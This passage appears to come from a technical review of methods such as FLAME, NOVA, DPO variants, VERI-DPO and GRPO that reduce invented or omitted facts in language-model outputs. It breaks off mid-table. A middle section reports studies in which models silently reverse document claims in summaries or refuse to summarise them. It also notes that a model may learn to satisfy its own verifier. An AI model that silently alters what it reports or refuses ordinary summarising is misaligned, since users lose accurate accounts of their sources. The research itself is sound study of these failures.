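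FLAME applies this lesson to general instruction training:

1. A model sorts the instructions into those that need factual answers and those that don't. "Give me a brief history of coffee" needs one, and a story about a pig that goes to the moon does not.
2. For factual instructions, the pre-trained model writes the training answers itself, guided by five human-written answers to similar instructions. For the rest, developers keep the human answers.
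3. After SFT, the model writes several responses to each new instruction and grades them for instruction-following, which gives ordinary preference pairs.
4. For factual instructions, a checker that can search for evidence also works out the precision of each response. The most and least precise responses form an extra pair, unless their instruction-following grades are too far apart.

The table gives the average number of correct and wrong facts per response for Llama-2 70B.

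| Training | Biographies | General factual questions | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 21.1 / 26.8 | 16.7 / 29.0 | 21.2 / 25.8 |
| SFT on FLAME's mixture | 19.9 / 19.5 | 18.3 / 27.7 | 19.3 / 22.4 |
| Human answers, then ordinary DPO | 24.6 / 35.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 26.8 |
| Human answers, then DPO on precision only | 19.8 / 23.9 | 17.5 / 19.0 | 20.0 / 15.9 |
| Full FLAME | 25.9 / 28.5 | 24.1 / 25.5 | 29.0 / 22.2 |

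Changing only the SFT data helped a good deal with biographies, where wrong facts fell by 7.3 and correct ones by 1.2. It did little for precision on FAVA, where correct and wrong facts both fell. Full FLAME did better, cutting wrong facts by 17% to 26% compared with ordinary training. Correct facts rose slightly on every test set, so the improvement did not come from shorter, less informative answers. The judge rated FLAME about equal to the ordinary model at following instructions, with a win rate of 51.2%.

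Training on precision alone removed more wrong facts than full FLAME did, but the resulting model gave 20% to 29% fewer correct facts than the ordinary DPO model and won only 40.8% of comparisons with it. The instruction-following pairs evidently stopped FLAME from cutting true content along with false.

FLAME did not fully undo the damage from instruction training. When Lin and colleagues simply showed the pre-trained model five example biographies, its precision was 53.1%, against 47.9% for full FLAME. (Its biographies were also much shorter, with 15.3 correct facts and 13.5 wrong ones.)

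Lin and colleagues did not measure omission. They counted correct facts whether or not the request called for them. They also dropped the penalty that *FActScore* applies to responses with fewer than 10 facts, assuming that their comparison of overall quality would account for answers that lacked detail. An average can also hide omissions that are concentrated in obscure subjects. In one of their examples, the ordinary model wrote a detailed biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, and got many facts wrong, while FLAME wrote a short one. Losing that detail is reasonable if FLAME left out only what the model didn't know, but we can't tell from fact counts whether it did. The figures also come from FLAME's own developers.

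### NOVA: choosing familiar training data

*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOVA, which discards most of the training examples and leaves the remaining answers unchanged, whereas FLAME rewrites the answers. NOVA is designed to select examples that are both well written and familiar to the model. The untuned model writes 10 responses to each instruction, and NOVA computes two scores from them.

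The *spread* score measures how much the 10 responses differ in meaning. NOVA takes the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the end of each response and calculates how widely the 10 lists scatter (their differential entropy, assuming a normal distribution). A model that has learned a subject tends to give similar answers each time, so a low spread suggests familiarity with the instruction.

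The *agreement* score measures familiarity with the example answer. A small model that judges whether one text implies another sorts the 10 responses into groups with the same meaning, and then finds the group that best matches the example answer. The score is that group's share of the 10 responses. If 7 of them mean the same as the example answer, it is 0.7, and if none does, it is close to 0. NOVA then combines the scores:

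Familiarity = agreement / spread

A separate model, trained on examples that language experts revised, rates the quality of each instruction and answer. NOVA ranks every example by familiarity and by quality, averages the two ranks and keeps the top few per cent.

Si and colleagues tested this on Llama-3 8B with two versions of Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions. The table shows results for the version with answers from GPT-4. Nuggets is an older filter that looks for useful examples without considering familiarity. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers. The "constraints met" column comes from FollowRAG, which uses programs to check whether responses follow instructions such as those on language, length, structure and keywords.

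| Training | Precision of biographies | Claims per biography | Constraints met | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.9% | 32.0 | 36.9% | 64.3 |
| 5% chosen by Nuggets | 47.2% | 42.3 | 38.5% | 66.2 |
| 5% chosen by NOVA | 50.5% | 33.8 | 37.8% | 64.6 |
| All examples, then FLAME's precision-only DPO | 46.3% | 27.6 | 37.2% | 56.2 |

NOVA raised precision by 8.6 points over training on all the data, and the biographies contained slightly more claims. The model never declined to write one. On LongFact, a test with much longer answers, its score rose from 82.6% to 87.7%. Instruction-following hardly changed on this dataset, but with the original, lower-quality Alpaca answers, the MT-Bench score rose from 51.9 to 60.5. The comparison with FLAME is not quite fair because it uses only the precision-based half of FLAME's preference tuning, which Lin and colleagues had found to harm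 instruction-following.

Multiplying precision by the number of claims suggests that NOVA's biographies had about 17 supported claims and 17 unsupported ones, while those from Nuggets, the older filter, had about 20 and 22. NOVA's biographies therefore contained fewer inventions but also fewer true facts. Which filter is better depends on how much harm an error does, as with responses A and B.

It is also unclear how much of NOVA's gain comes from choosing familiar examples. Nuggets, which ignores familiarity, achieved more than half of NOVA's improvement in precision. Part of the benefit may come from training on a twentieth of the data, which gives the model fewer unfamiliar facts to learn. But familiarity clearly contributed something, because precision reached only 43.7% when Si and colleagues selected examples by NOVA's quality score alone.

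Familiarity alone would be a poor guide for choosing training examples. Selecting by it raised precision to 55.6%, the highest of any version, but the MT-Bench score fell to 48.6. Si and colleagues explain that this method ignores the complexity of the instruction and the fluency of the answer. The agreement score may add to the problem because it probably favours requests with short or simple answers, since two long answers rarely imply each other completely.

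NOVA's evaluation includes one measure of omission, the share of the request's constraints that the answers met, which rose by less than one point. To assess content, Si and colleagues counted claims and refusals but didn't check whether the answers contained the facts that a reader needed.

### When the model disagrees with its source

The inventions described so far occur when a model has too little knowledge of a subject. Preference tuning can also cause errors when the model has good knowledge of the subject but its source is wrong. If a user asks for a summary of a leaflet that tells parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs, the summary should report that advice, ideally with a warning. If it changed "stomachs" to "backs" without saying so, a safety officer checking leaflets could miss the dangerous advice.

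In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 940 pairs of documents to measure how often this happens. Each document is about 264 words long and presents a claim as the conclusion of a large research project. The two documents in a pair differ only in the claim. One contains a claim that models generally accept, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the other contains an opposing claim, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. The pairs cover safety topics (health misinformation, false science and social stereotypes), plain facts and mathematics, and contested questions such as immigration policy.

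Models had to summarise each document in one sentence. A judge then decided whether the summary reported the claim faithfully. A clearly separate disclaimer counted as faithful, while softening the claim, calling it false within the summary, adding a correction, treating the document as fiction, refusing and reversing the claim all counted as unfaithful. On a sample of 100 summaries, the judge's decisions matched the majority view of five people every time. The main measure is

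Gap = faithful summaries of accepted claims (%) − faithful summaries of opposing claims (%)

A model that is merely bad at summarising would do badly on both kinds of document, so its gap would be near zero. A positive gap means the model treats a claim differently because of its content.

Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap after each training stage in two families of open models, Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, whose developers publish the intermediate versions. The last stage is reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

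| Model | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO | Gap after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap in faithfulness between summaries of accepted claims and summaries of opposing claims at least doubled during DPO in every case, and reinforcement learning did little to close it. Tulu-3 70B summarised 97% of accepted claims faithfully both before and after DPO, but its rate for opposing claims fell from 93% to 66%.

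The type of error changed too. On safety topics, Tulu-3 70B silently reversed 6.2% of opposing claims after SFT and 46.9% after DPO. Softened claims, which at least give the reader a hint, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. These tests began with the line "You are a helpful assistant". Without it, silent reversals rose from 3.9% to 27.2%, and the model more often openly labelled the claim as false.

A silent reversal is both an omission and an invention. In one case, the document claimed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. The prompt told GPT-4o to report only what the document stated, but its summary said that an international study had found consistent evidence refuting the claim. The summary left out the document's conclusion and made up a finding that no study in the document had reached. A fact-checker might well pass it, since radiation does not always kill immediately,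 but a check against the source would reveal both errors. Among the other unfaithful responses, a refusal only omits content and a correction after a faithful summary only adds it, but the gap counts all of these equally.

Other models had similar gaps with different errors behind them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap of the 22 models tested with this prompt, at 32.3 points, but on safety topics it silently reversed only 1.3% of opposing claims and refused to summarise 46.6%. Silent reversals may also be much rarer in everyday use. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, they found only 2 reversals in 4,592 responses. The models still summarised 37% to 46% of the posts unfaithfully when asked directly, mostly by softening the claims. (The posts had no accurate twins, so some of this may be ordinary bad summarising.)

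### Is safety training responsible?

To test whether safety training causes the gap, Zahraei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 8B on Tulu-3's data twice, once with all of the data and once without the examples in which the assistant refused, gave warnings or otherwise showed safety behaviour. In the second run, they repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same. The results after DPO were as follows.

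| Training data | Gap, all topics | Gap, safety topics | Gap, facts and mathematics | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 21.8 | 40.4 | 20.8 | 80.1 |
| Safety examples removed | 20.2 | 32.9 | 25.0 | 48.4 |

In Zahraei and colleagues' experiments, safety training contributed to unfaithfulness on safety topics, but the results don't show that it was a primary driver, as they claim. Removing the safety examples cut the gap on those topics by less than a fifth, made the model much less safe, and widened the gap on facts and mathematics. DPO added 11.5 points to the overall gap without safety data and 12.1 points with it. Most of the effect must come from something else in the training, or from what the model had already learned.

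They propose that the preference pairs penalise repeating a dangerous claim more than changing it. If the people or models choosing between responses want them to be harmless, they may reject even an accurate summary because it repeats such a claim, and object much less to one that alters it. DPO would then teach the model that repeating dangerous claims is the worse mistake, and the model would extend this to other claims it believes are false.

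The evidence for this proposal is mixed. Zahraei and colleagues gave Tulu-3's reward model, which predicts which response people would prefer, pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers written from templates. It preferred the faithful answer in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety topics, although the proposal would suggest the opposite. On plain factual errors, it preferred the faithful answer in only 23.1% of pairs, as the proposal would suggest. The researchers also note that they have not separated the effect of DPO from that of the preferences it learns from, since another training method might learn the same thing from those preferences.

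Changing the preference data helped. Zahraei and colleagues started from the SFT checkpoint of Tulu-3 8B and repeated the DPO stage with 1,119 new pairs, in which the preferred response was always a faithful summary of an opposing claim. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, and faithful summaries of opposing claims rose from 74% to 87%. They did not test the retrained model's safety or general ability, so it is unknown whether the retraining harmed either.

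## Does preference tuning remove inventions without removing content?

The response pairs used in preference tuning largely determine whether it reduces inventions and whether it also removes useful content. Ordinary DPO added more wrong facts than right ones to biographies in Lin and colleagues' tests, and it made silent reversals more common in Zahraei and colleagues' tests. Both groups got better results from DPO by training on different pairs.

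### The DPO loss

Each training example has a prompt *x*, a chosen response *y⁺* and a rejected response *y⁻*. Training adjusts the model to lower the following number, averaged over all the pairs:

Loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(*y⁺*|*x*) / π_ref(*y⁺*|*x*) ) − log( π(*y⁻*|*x*) / π_ref(*y⁻*|*x*) ) ] )

- π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model being trained would write the whole response *y* after the prompt *x*.
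- π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training. If the ratio of the two is above 1, training has made the response more likely.
- β is a fixed number that controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- −log turns the result into a penalty, which is close to 0 when σ is close to 1 and grows as σ falls.

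At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. The bracket rises to 1.39, and with β = 0.5 the loss falls to 0.41. With β = 0.05 the same change lowers the loss only to 0.66, so a small β lets training push the model further from its starting point.

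The loss compares whole responses and does not identify which claim made one of them worse, so the model can learn any difference that recurs across the pairs, including length and tone. It also learns nothing about content that both responses lack. If every summary a model writes omits a patient's new blood thinner, comparing those summaries cannot teach the model to mention the drug.

The loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. Researchers in machine translation often use a variant called contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which omits the frozen copy and adds a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

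### Why pairs chosen for fewer errors teach brevity

Suppose a model writes two summaries of the same document, one with 5 claims and one with 15, and every claim has a 10% chance of being wrong. The short summary will contain fewer errors 63% of the time, the long one will contain fewer 11% of the time, and they will tie otherwise. A developer who discards the ties and always prefers the summary with fewer errors will choose the short one in about 85% of the remaining pairs. Training on these pairs with DPO will make short summaries more likely without making any claim more accurate.

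A checker that wrongly flags 10% of true claims will also produce a preference for shorter summaries, even when neither summary in a pair contains a mistake.

Comparing error rates instead of error counts only partly solves the problem. In the example, the short summary has a 59% chance of being perfect and the long one a 21% chance, so a developer who looks for perfect summaries will mostly find short ones. Vague summaries have a similar advantage, because "the patient received treatment" is harder to get wrong than the name and dose of a drug. Developers therefore need pairs that differ in accuracy but contain about the same amount of information.

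### Corrupting a good summary or correcting a bad one

One way to keep the chosen and rejected responses similar in content is to make the rejected one by damaging a good summary. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) does this with a reference summary as the chosen response. A program finds the names and other specific entities in the reference, and a language model replaces them with false ones. The model then paraphrases one or more sentences and adds information that the source does not contain.

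The rejected summary contains much the same content as the chosen one, plus false material, so training on the pair does little to teach the model to drop true facts. Lakara and colleagues tested the method on four sizes of Qwen2.5. GPT-4o judged each summary's faithfulness (the share of its statements that the source supported) and rated its completeness against the reference summary from 1 to 5.

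| Model size | Faithfulness: original / SFT / DPO | Completeness: original / SFT / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 / 0.73 / 0.77 | 2.57 / 2.54 / 2.66 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 / 0.84 / 0.86 | 3.22 / 3.15 / 3.20 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 / 0.93 / 0.93 | 3.30 / 3.52 / 3.43 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 / 0.96 / 0.96 | 3.30 / 3.79 / 3.80 |

DPO made the smallest model more faithful without making it less complete. But at 3 billion parameters, DPO did no better than SFT on faithfulness and slightly worse on completeness, and at 7 billion the two were practically identical. Most of the larger models' improvement in completeness came from imitating the reference summaries. The loss of DPO's advantage at larger sizes is a reason for caution about preference tuning more generally, because the other experiments in this section also trained models of 13 billion parameters or fewer.

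The type of corruption in the rejected summaries also mattered. For the smallest model, inserting only false entities gave a faithfulness score of 0.71, slightly below the 0.73 from SFT alone. Altering one sentence as well gave 0.77, but altering half or more of the sentences gave 0.71 again. Lakara and colleagues suggest that a heavily rewritten summary differs from the original in style, and that the model learns the style instead of the facts. Using three rejected summaries for each chosen one did not improve on standard DPO. None of the corruptions deleted a fact, so the training never directly penalised an omission.

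Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, worked in the opposite direction. Their model summarised a hospital stay as discharge instructions, a detector flagged unsupported statements, and the model revised its summary. The revision became the chosen response and the first draft the rejected one. An advantage of this method is that the rejected text contains the model's own mistakes.

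In a blinded review, clinicians counted 29 hallucinations in summaries from the original Llama-3.1 8B and 15 after DPO. Unsupported additions fell from 21 to 7, while statements that contradicted the source stayed at 8. SFT on instructions written by clinicians had raised the total to 57, probably because the clinicians included information that was not in the source text. The average relevance rating rose from 3.23 to 3.90 after DPO, so the summaries did not become obviously less useful. But this rating does not measure missing facts, and a detector-guided revision can fix an unsupported sentence by deleting it.

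### Agreement between imperfect metrics

Another option is to let automatic metrics choose between two summaries that the model has written itself. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, did this in three steps:

1. The model writes two summaries with nearly the same wording, for example the two that it considers most probable.
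2. Two metrics score both summaries against the source. One measures similarity of meaning, and the other estimates whether the source implies the summary.
3. If the metrics prefer the same summary, the pair enters the training set. If they disagree, the pair is dropped.

The metrics disagreed on 27% to 37% of the pairs. Removing those pairs improved the final factuality score in 11 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in 5.

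A model is less likely to learn style or length when the two texts in each preference pair have near-identical wording. When Ye and colleagues trained BART, a small, older summarisation model, on such pairs for news articles, its score on a separate factuality metric rose from 61.9 to 86.6. With pairs that shared much less wording, it reached only 72.0. Newer models started higher and gained less. A 3-billion-parameter Llama went from 86.1 to 88.7, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 82.5 to 83.2.

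These gains probably came with some loss of content. Ye and colleagues used a ChatGPT model to compare summaries on informativeness, coherence and readability as well as factuality. Summaries from the tuned models won only 39% to 51% of comparisons with those from the models before preference tuning. When requested, ChatGPT's explanations included the extra detail in the winning summaries. Ye and colleagues describe the tuned models' summaries as more abstract, with some unnecessary details left out to lower the risk of error.

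Whether this counts as omission depends on what the summary needed to contain. Each summary had to reduce an article or Reddit post to one sentence of roughly 20 to 30 words, which meant leaving out nearly everything. Still, two sentences that differ by a single word can differ in how specific they are, and matching the wording of each pair evidently did not stop the model from giving less specific detail.

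### Labels for single sentences

*FactAlign*, an earlier method from Huang and Chen (2024), used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of good or bad for each response rather than preference pairs. Huang and Chen extended KTO to single sentences. They labeled a sentence good only if the evidence supported every claim in it, and a whole response good if its F1@100 (F1@K with K set to 100) exceeded 0.75.

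Sentence labels mark where an invention is, which an ordinary preference pair cannot do, but they cannot mark omissions because a missing sentence cannot be labelled. FactAlign relied on its score for the whole response, which rewards making more claims, to keep the model from saying less.

The result was a much longer answer. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average number of claims rose from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Multiplying these averages suggests that each answer went from about 52 supported claims to 108, and from about 15 unsupported claims to 28. The F1@100 score rose from 61.7 to 86.5 even though the reader now faced nearly twice as many inventions. (Huang and Chen's printed formula counts every claim towards recall, but their reported scores fit the usual version, which counts only supported claims.)

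The responses were longer partly because each test prompt included a request for as many details and examples as possible. Huang and Chen could make the model more precise by labelling more responses by precision, or make it include more information by labelling more by recall. But they had to mix in general preference data to keep the model from repeating itself. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) measured a gain of 2.68 points for the released FactAlign model but a loss of 2.64 when they retrained it without that general data.

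### VERI-DPO: keeping the amount of content similar

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) address the bias towards brevity directly in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*. Their method, VERI-DPO, trains Llama-3.1 8B to write the part of a discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay.

For each of 72 patients, they took 30 sets of excerpts from the medical record and had the model write eight summaries of each set. A verifier, trained on claims that clinicians had labelled, then checked every claim against the patient's notes. It sorted the claims into three groups: supported, contradicted by the record, and not addressed by the record. Each summary received a score, which Liu and colleagues call its utility:

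Utility = *A* − 3*B* − 0.5*C* + 0.25 × min(*n*, 12) − 2*Dn* − 2*M*

*A*, *B* and *C* are the numbers of supported, contradicted and not-addressed claims, and *n* is their total. *D* is the fraction of the summary that is repetition, and *M* counts stray text about the task itself. The table shows the scores of three imaginary summaries with no repetition or stray text.

| Summary | Supported | Contradicted | Not addressed | Calculation | Utility |
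|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and accurate | 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 − 0 − 1 + 3 | 12 |
| Detailed with errors | 9 | 3 | 2 | 9 − 9 − 1 + 3 | 2 |
| Short | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 − 0 − 0 + 1 | 5 |

The short summary scores higher than the detailed one with errors, although it contains fewer than half as many supported claims. If the score alone decided, DPO could learn from this pair that leaving things out is better. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a pair only if it meets all of these conditions:

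- The chosen summary's utility is at least 2 points higher.
- The two summaries differ by at most six claims.
- The verifier labels at most two claims in the chosen summary as contradicted, and is strongly confident about at most one of them.
- The rejected summary has at least one claim that the verifier is strongly confident is contradicted.

The short summary has 4 claims and the summary with errors has 14, so the six-claim rule excludes that pair. The two detailed summaries have 12 and 14 claims and can form a pair if the verifier assigns high confidence to one of the contradictions.

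A limit of six claims is fairly loose. A summary with 8 supported claims and nothing else would score 10, and it could still be chosen over the 14-claim summary with errors. The 1,513 surviving pairs were nevertheless well matched, with the chosen summary containing 0.13 more claims on average than the rejected one. The utility also often rewards adding claims. Below 12 claims, adding one that is either supported or contradicted raises the expected score whenever the chance of contradiction is under 31%.

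### What VERI-DPO achieved

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 120 sets of excerpts from 20 other patients. They compared it with the original model, a version trained with SFT on the chosen summaries, and a slower system that writes eight summaries each time and uses the verifier to pick the best. GPT-4o, which was not used to build the pairs, served as a separate judge.

| Method | Contradicted claims (own verifier) | Contradicted claims (GPT-4o) | Supported claims per summary (GPT-4o) | Length in characters |
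|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.7% | 11.6% | 12.0 | 1,855 |
| SFT on chosen summaries | 10.1% | 10.0% | 12.8 | 1,865 |
| Best of eight | 3.4% | 8.3% | 14.4 | 1,900 |
| VERI-DPO | 1.9% | 6.4% | 14.6 | 2,159 |

The rate of contradictions fell without the summaries getting shorter. It fell by 82% when measured by the verifier that chose the preference pairs, but by 45% when measured by GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is the better guide, because a model trained on one verifier's preferences may learn to score well on that verifier without becoming equally accurate. SFT on good examples alone helped little, which suggests that the model needed the contrast with rejected summaries.

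Contradictions are only some of the inventions, because a claim that the record does not address is also unsupported. Based on the published averages, GPT-4o found about 4.3 such claims per summary from the original model and about 3.6 per summary from VERI-DPO. Counting both kinds, inventions fell from about 35% of all claims to about 25%. That is an improvement, but it leaves far more unsupported material than the 6.4% figure suggests.

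Two medical-text researchers, neither a practising clinician, also each compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model had written which. Across their 100 judgements, they preferred VERI-DPO for factual faithfulness 56 times and the original model 18 times, with no clear preference in the rest. For keeping medically important information, they preferred VERI-DPO 47 times and the original model 20 times. Their agreement was modest, with kappas of 0.36 to 0.41.

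The improvement was much smaller on 1,000 patients from a later dataset from the same hospital. According to GPT-4o, contradicted claims fell from 11.2% to 10.2%, and claims that the record did not address fell from 7.2% to 4.8%. The number of claims per summary barely changed, at just over 10 for both models. More than half of VERI-DPO's summaries still contained at least one contradiction. Liu and colleagues had decided on the whole analysis before looking at these results, so they are probably the more realistic estimate of what the method would achieve elsewhere.

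### Did the controls on content matter?

Liu and colleagues built new preference pairs without the six-claim rule, the reward for coverage, or the penalties for repetition and stray text. Instead, they ranked the summaries by average score per claim. The chosen summaries had 1.56 fewer claims on average than the rejected ones, which confirms that averaging the score over claims does not remove the bias towards shorter summaries.

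They trained three models on each set of pairs. The table gives the averages, along with those for a set whose chosen and rejected summaries were picked at random.

| Pairs used for DPO | Contradicted claims (GPT-4o) | Supported claims per summary (GPT-4o) | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 7.4% | 13.1 | 1.8% |
| No controls on content | 8.6% | 12.4 | 9.0% |
| Random | 10.2% | 11.6 | 8.4% |

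Without the controls, the model lost less than one supported claim per summary and repeated itself more, but its summaries did not shrink to a few safe sentences. Liu and colleagues removed several controls at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the six-claim rule contributed. Their conditions on confident contradictions seem less important, because without them GPT-4o found slightly more supported claims (13.9) and about the same rate of contradictions (7.1%).

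The random pairs confirm that the verifier's judgements were useful, which is surprising because the individual judgements were so unreliable. When the verifier was strongly confident that a claim was contradicted, it was right only about 29% of the time, against a base rate of about 8%. But the rejected summaries averaged 4.8 claims labelled as contradicted, while the chosen ones averaged 0.5. A difference that large can identify the worse summary even when most of the individual labels are wrong.

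### Equal claim counts do not show that the important facts remain

VERI-DPO's utility has the same weakness as claim-count recall, because it counts every supported claim equally, regardless of importance. For example, VERI-DPO could prefer a summary that omits a patient's new blood thinner over a similar one that mentions it, because the first contains one fewer contradiction. Training on that preference could teach the model to omit the drug.

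The number of supported claims therefore can't show that VERI-DPO avoided harmful omissions. The 47-to-20 preference for medically important information is better evidence, because the two researchers looked at what the summaries contained. It shows that VERI-DPO usually did better than the original model on the pairs where they saw a difference, but not how many important facts either model left out. Measuring that would require listing the critical facts in each record and checking the summaries for them, as Fox and colleagues did for medical notes.

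Developers could use the same list to improve the training pairs by keeping only those in which the chosen summary includes every critical fact found in the rejected one. Training would then not reward a model for swapping an important fact for a trivial one. This filter would not help with facts missing from all eight summaries, because DPO learns from differences between the chosen and rejected summaries. Developers would have to add those facts to the chosen summary or train on them in another way.

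### Machine translation: targeting both errors together

A translation should convey everything in its source and add nothing, so the source serves as a list of required content. This makes translation one of the few tasks where researchers have used preference tuning to target both omissions and inventions.

Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024), in *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, used a word aligner, a program that matches each source word with its counterpart in the translation. They gave every translation a coverage score:

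Coverage = 100 × (source words with a match in the translation) / (all source words)

They collected translations of the same sentences from people, ChatGPT and a commercial system (usually DeepL). The translation with the highest coverage became the chosen response and the one with the lowest the rejected response. They dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 5 points or whose meanings were too similar. They also removed chosen translations that mostly copied the source, because an untranslated sentence matches itself almost perfectly. They used the remaining pairs, about 20,000, to train the translation model ALMA-13B with DPO.

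To see whether the errors became rarer, three volunteers graded 100 Chinese-to-English translations without knowing which model had produced them.

| Severity | Hallucination before | Hallucination after | Omission before | Omission after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 75.7% | 56.0% | 80.0% |
| Small | 21.0% | 17.3% | 25.3% | 16.7% |
| Partial | 11.3% | 7.0% | 13.7% | 5.3% |
| Full | 3.7% | 0% | 4.3% | 0% |

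Omission and invention both fell, and omission fell by more. That makes sense because coverage is a form of recall. Invention probably fell because a made-up passage often replaces a real one.

These figures exaggerate the general benefit. Wu and colleagues chose the 100 sentences on which the original model had scored worst, and another model of equal quality would probably do better on those sentences because its mistakes would fall on different ones. Chinese to English also had the largest gain of any direction on GPT-4's combined score for hallucination and omission. Averaged over ten directions, that score (out of 100) rose by 5.0 points on the 100 worst sentences in each direction and by 1.2 on the 500 worst. Across the full test sets, one standard measure of translation quality rose slightly and another fell.

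In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) focused on severe hallucinations. They translated millions of English sentences, used a detector to find bad translations, and paired each one with a better alternative. Training on these pairs, mixed with general translation pairs to protect quality, cut the hallucination rate by an average of 96% across five language pairs and by 89% for three target languages not included in the training. These hallucinations were already rare before training, occurring in 0.01% to 0.46% of translations.

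Tang and colleagues did not measure omissions separately. Their detector scores how closely a translation matches its source in meaning, so a translation that left out most of a sentence could also count as a hallucination. They used the same detector to choose the pairs and to measure the improvement, which may have made the method look more effective than it is. The same concern applies to VERI-DPO's verifier.

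Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *M²PO* that widely used quality metrics often give high scores to fluent translations that omit or invent content. They therefore multiply the quality score by 1.0 if the translation fully matches the source, 0.7 or 0.3 if it partly matches, and 0.1 if it doesn't match. A serious omission might then reduce a fluent translation's score from 90 to 27, while a plainer but complete translation would keep its score of 80.

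M²PO also ranks eight translations and pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. Training on only the best and the worst would miss many partial errors, which tend to fall in the middle of the ranking.

After M²PO training, the share of translations with partial errors fell to 3.0%, compared with about 6% for both SFT and standard CPO. In a blind evaluation of 450 translations, experts judged that 72.7% of the original model's translations fully matched their source, compared with 89.1% after training. The experts' average quality rating rose from 3.5 to 4.4 out of 5, so faithfulness improved without the partial loss of general quality seen with word alignment. A translation can fall short of a full match because of an omission or an invention, and the results do not separate the two. M²PO probably reduced both, since it penalises both, but one may have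 fallen much more than the other.

*Mending the Holes* (2026) later used word alignment in reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. Its reward combines alignment with a quality estimate and a check on the language of the output, and the paper reports better translations across more than 1,400 language directions.

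## Can one reward reduce both errors in long answers?

Preference tuning usually learns from responses that the model wrote before training began. Reinforcement learning scores new responses as the model changes, so it can penalise mistakes that only appear during training. But it is hard for a single score to reflect both what a long answer gets wrong and what it leaves out. Some rewards have raised the number of supported claims while lowering the number of unsupported ones. It is less certain that they also reduce omission, because most tests count claims instead of measuring true recall.

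### How group-relative training works

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. It works like this:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt.
2. A reward function gives each response a number.
3. Each response gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group.
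4. Training makes every token (piece of text) in the above-average responses more probable and every token in the below-average ones less probable. A cap limits how far one update can move each probability.
5. A further term, the KL penalty, usually discourages the model from drifting far from a frozen copy of itself.
6. The updated model writes new responses, and the process repeats.

The formula for the advantage is

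Advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four responses receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.14. The best response has an advantage of 1.41 and the worst has −1.41. The two in the middle have an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing from them.

Older methods train a second large model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers often run GRPO with many more responses per prompt than other methods, because the advantage depends entirely on the comparison within the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per prompt. Long factual answers take a lot of work to check, and two of the studies discussed below used only 4 and 8.

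Like DPO, GRPO can't correct an omission that all the responses share. It also applies one advantage to a whole response, so an invented date in an above-average answer becomes more probable along with the true claims around it.

The original version of GRPO averages each response's effect over its length, so a bad long response is penalised less per token than a bad short one. *OR Else* (2026) describes a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, whose developers found that the original could favour longer responses.

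### A reward for precision, detail and quality

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward for long factual answers. (Later researchers call the method FactGRPO.) If a response contains *T* claims and a verifier finds support for *F* of them, then

Reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × *Q*

The first part is close to precision. The second rewards detail, with each extra supported claim worth less than the one before. *Q* is 1 if a judge rates the response above the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

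Suppose one answer has 9 supported claims out of 10 and another has 24 out of 30. The table leaves out the judge's part.

| Answer | *F*/(*T* + 1) | log(1 + *F*) | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.01 | Total, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.818 | 2.303 | 0.818 | 0.841 | 1.048 |
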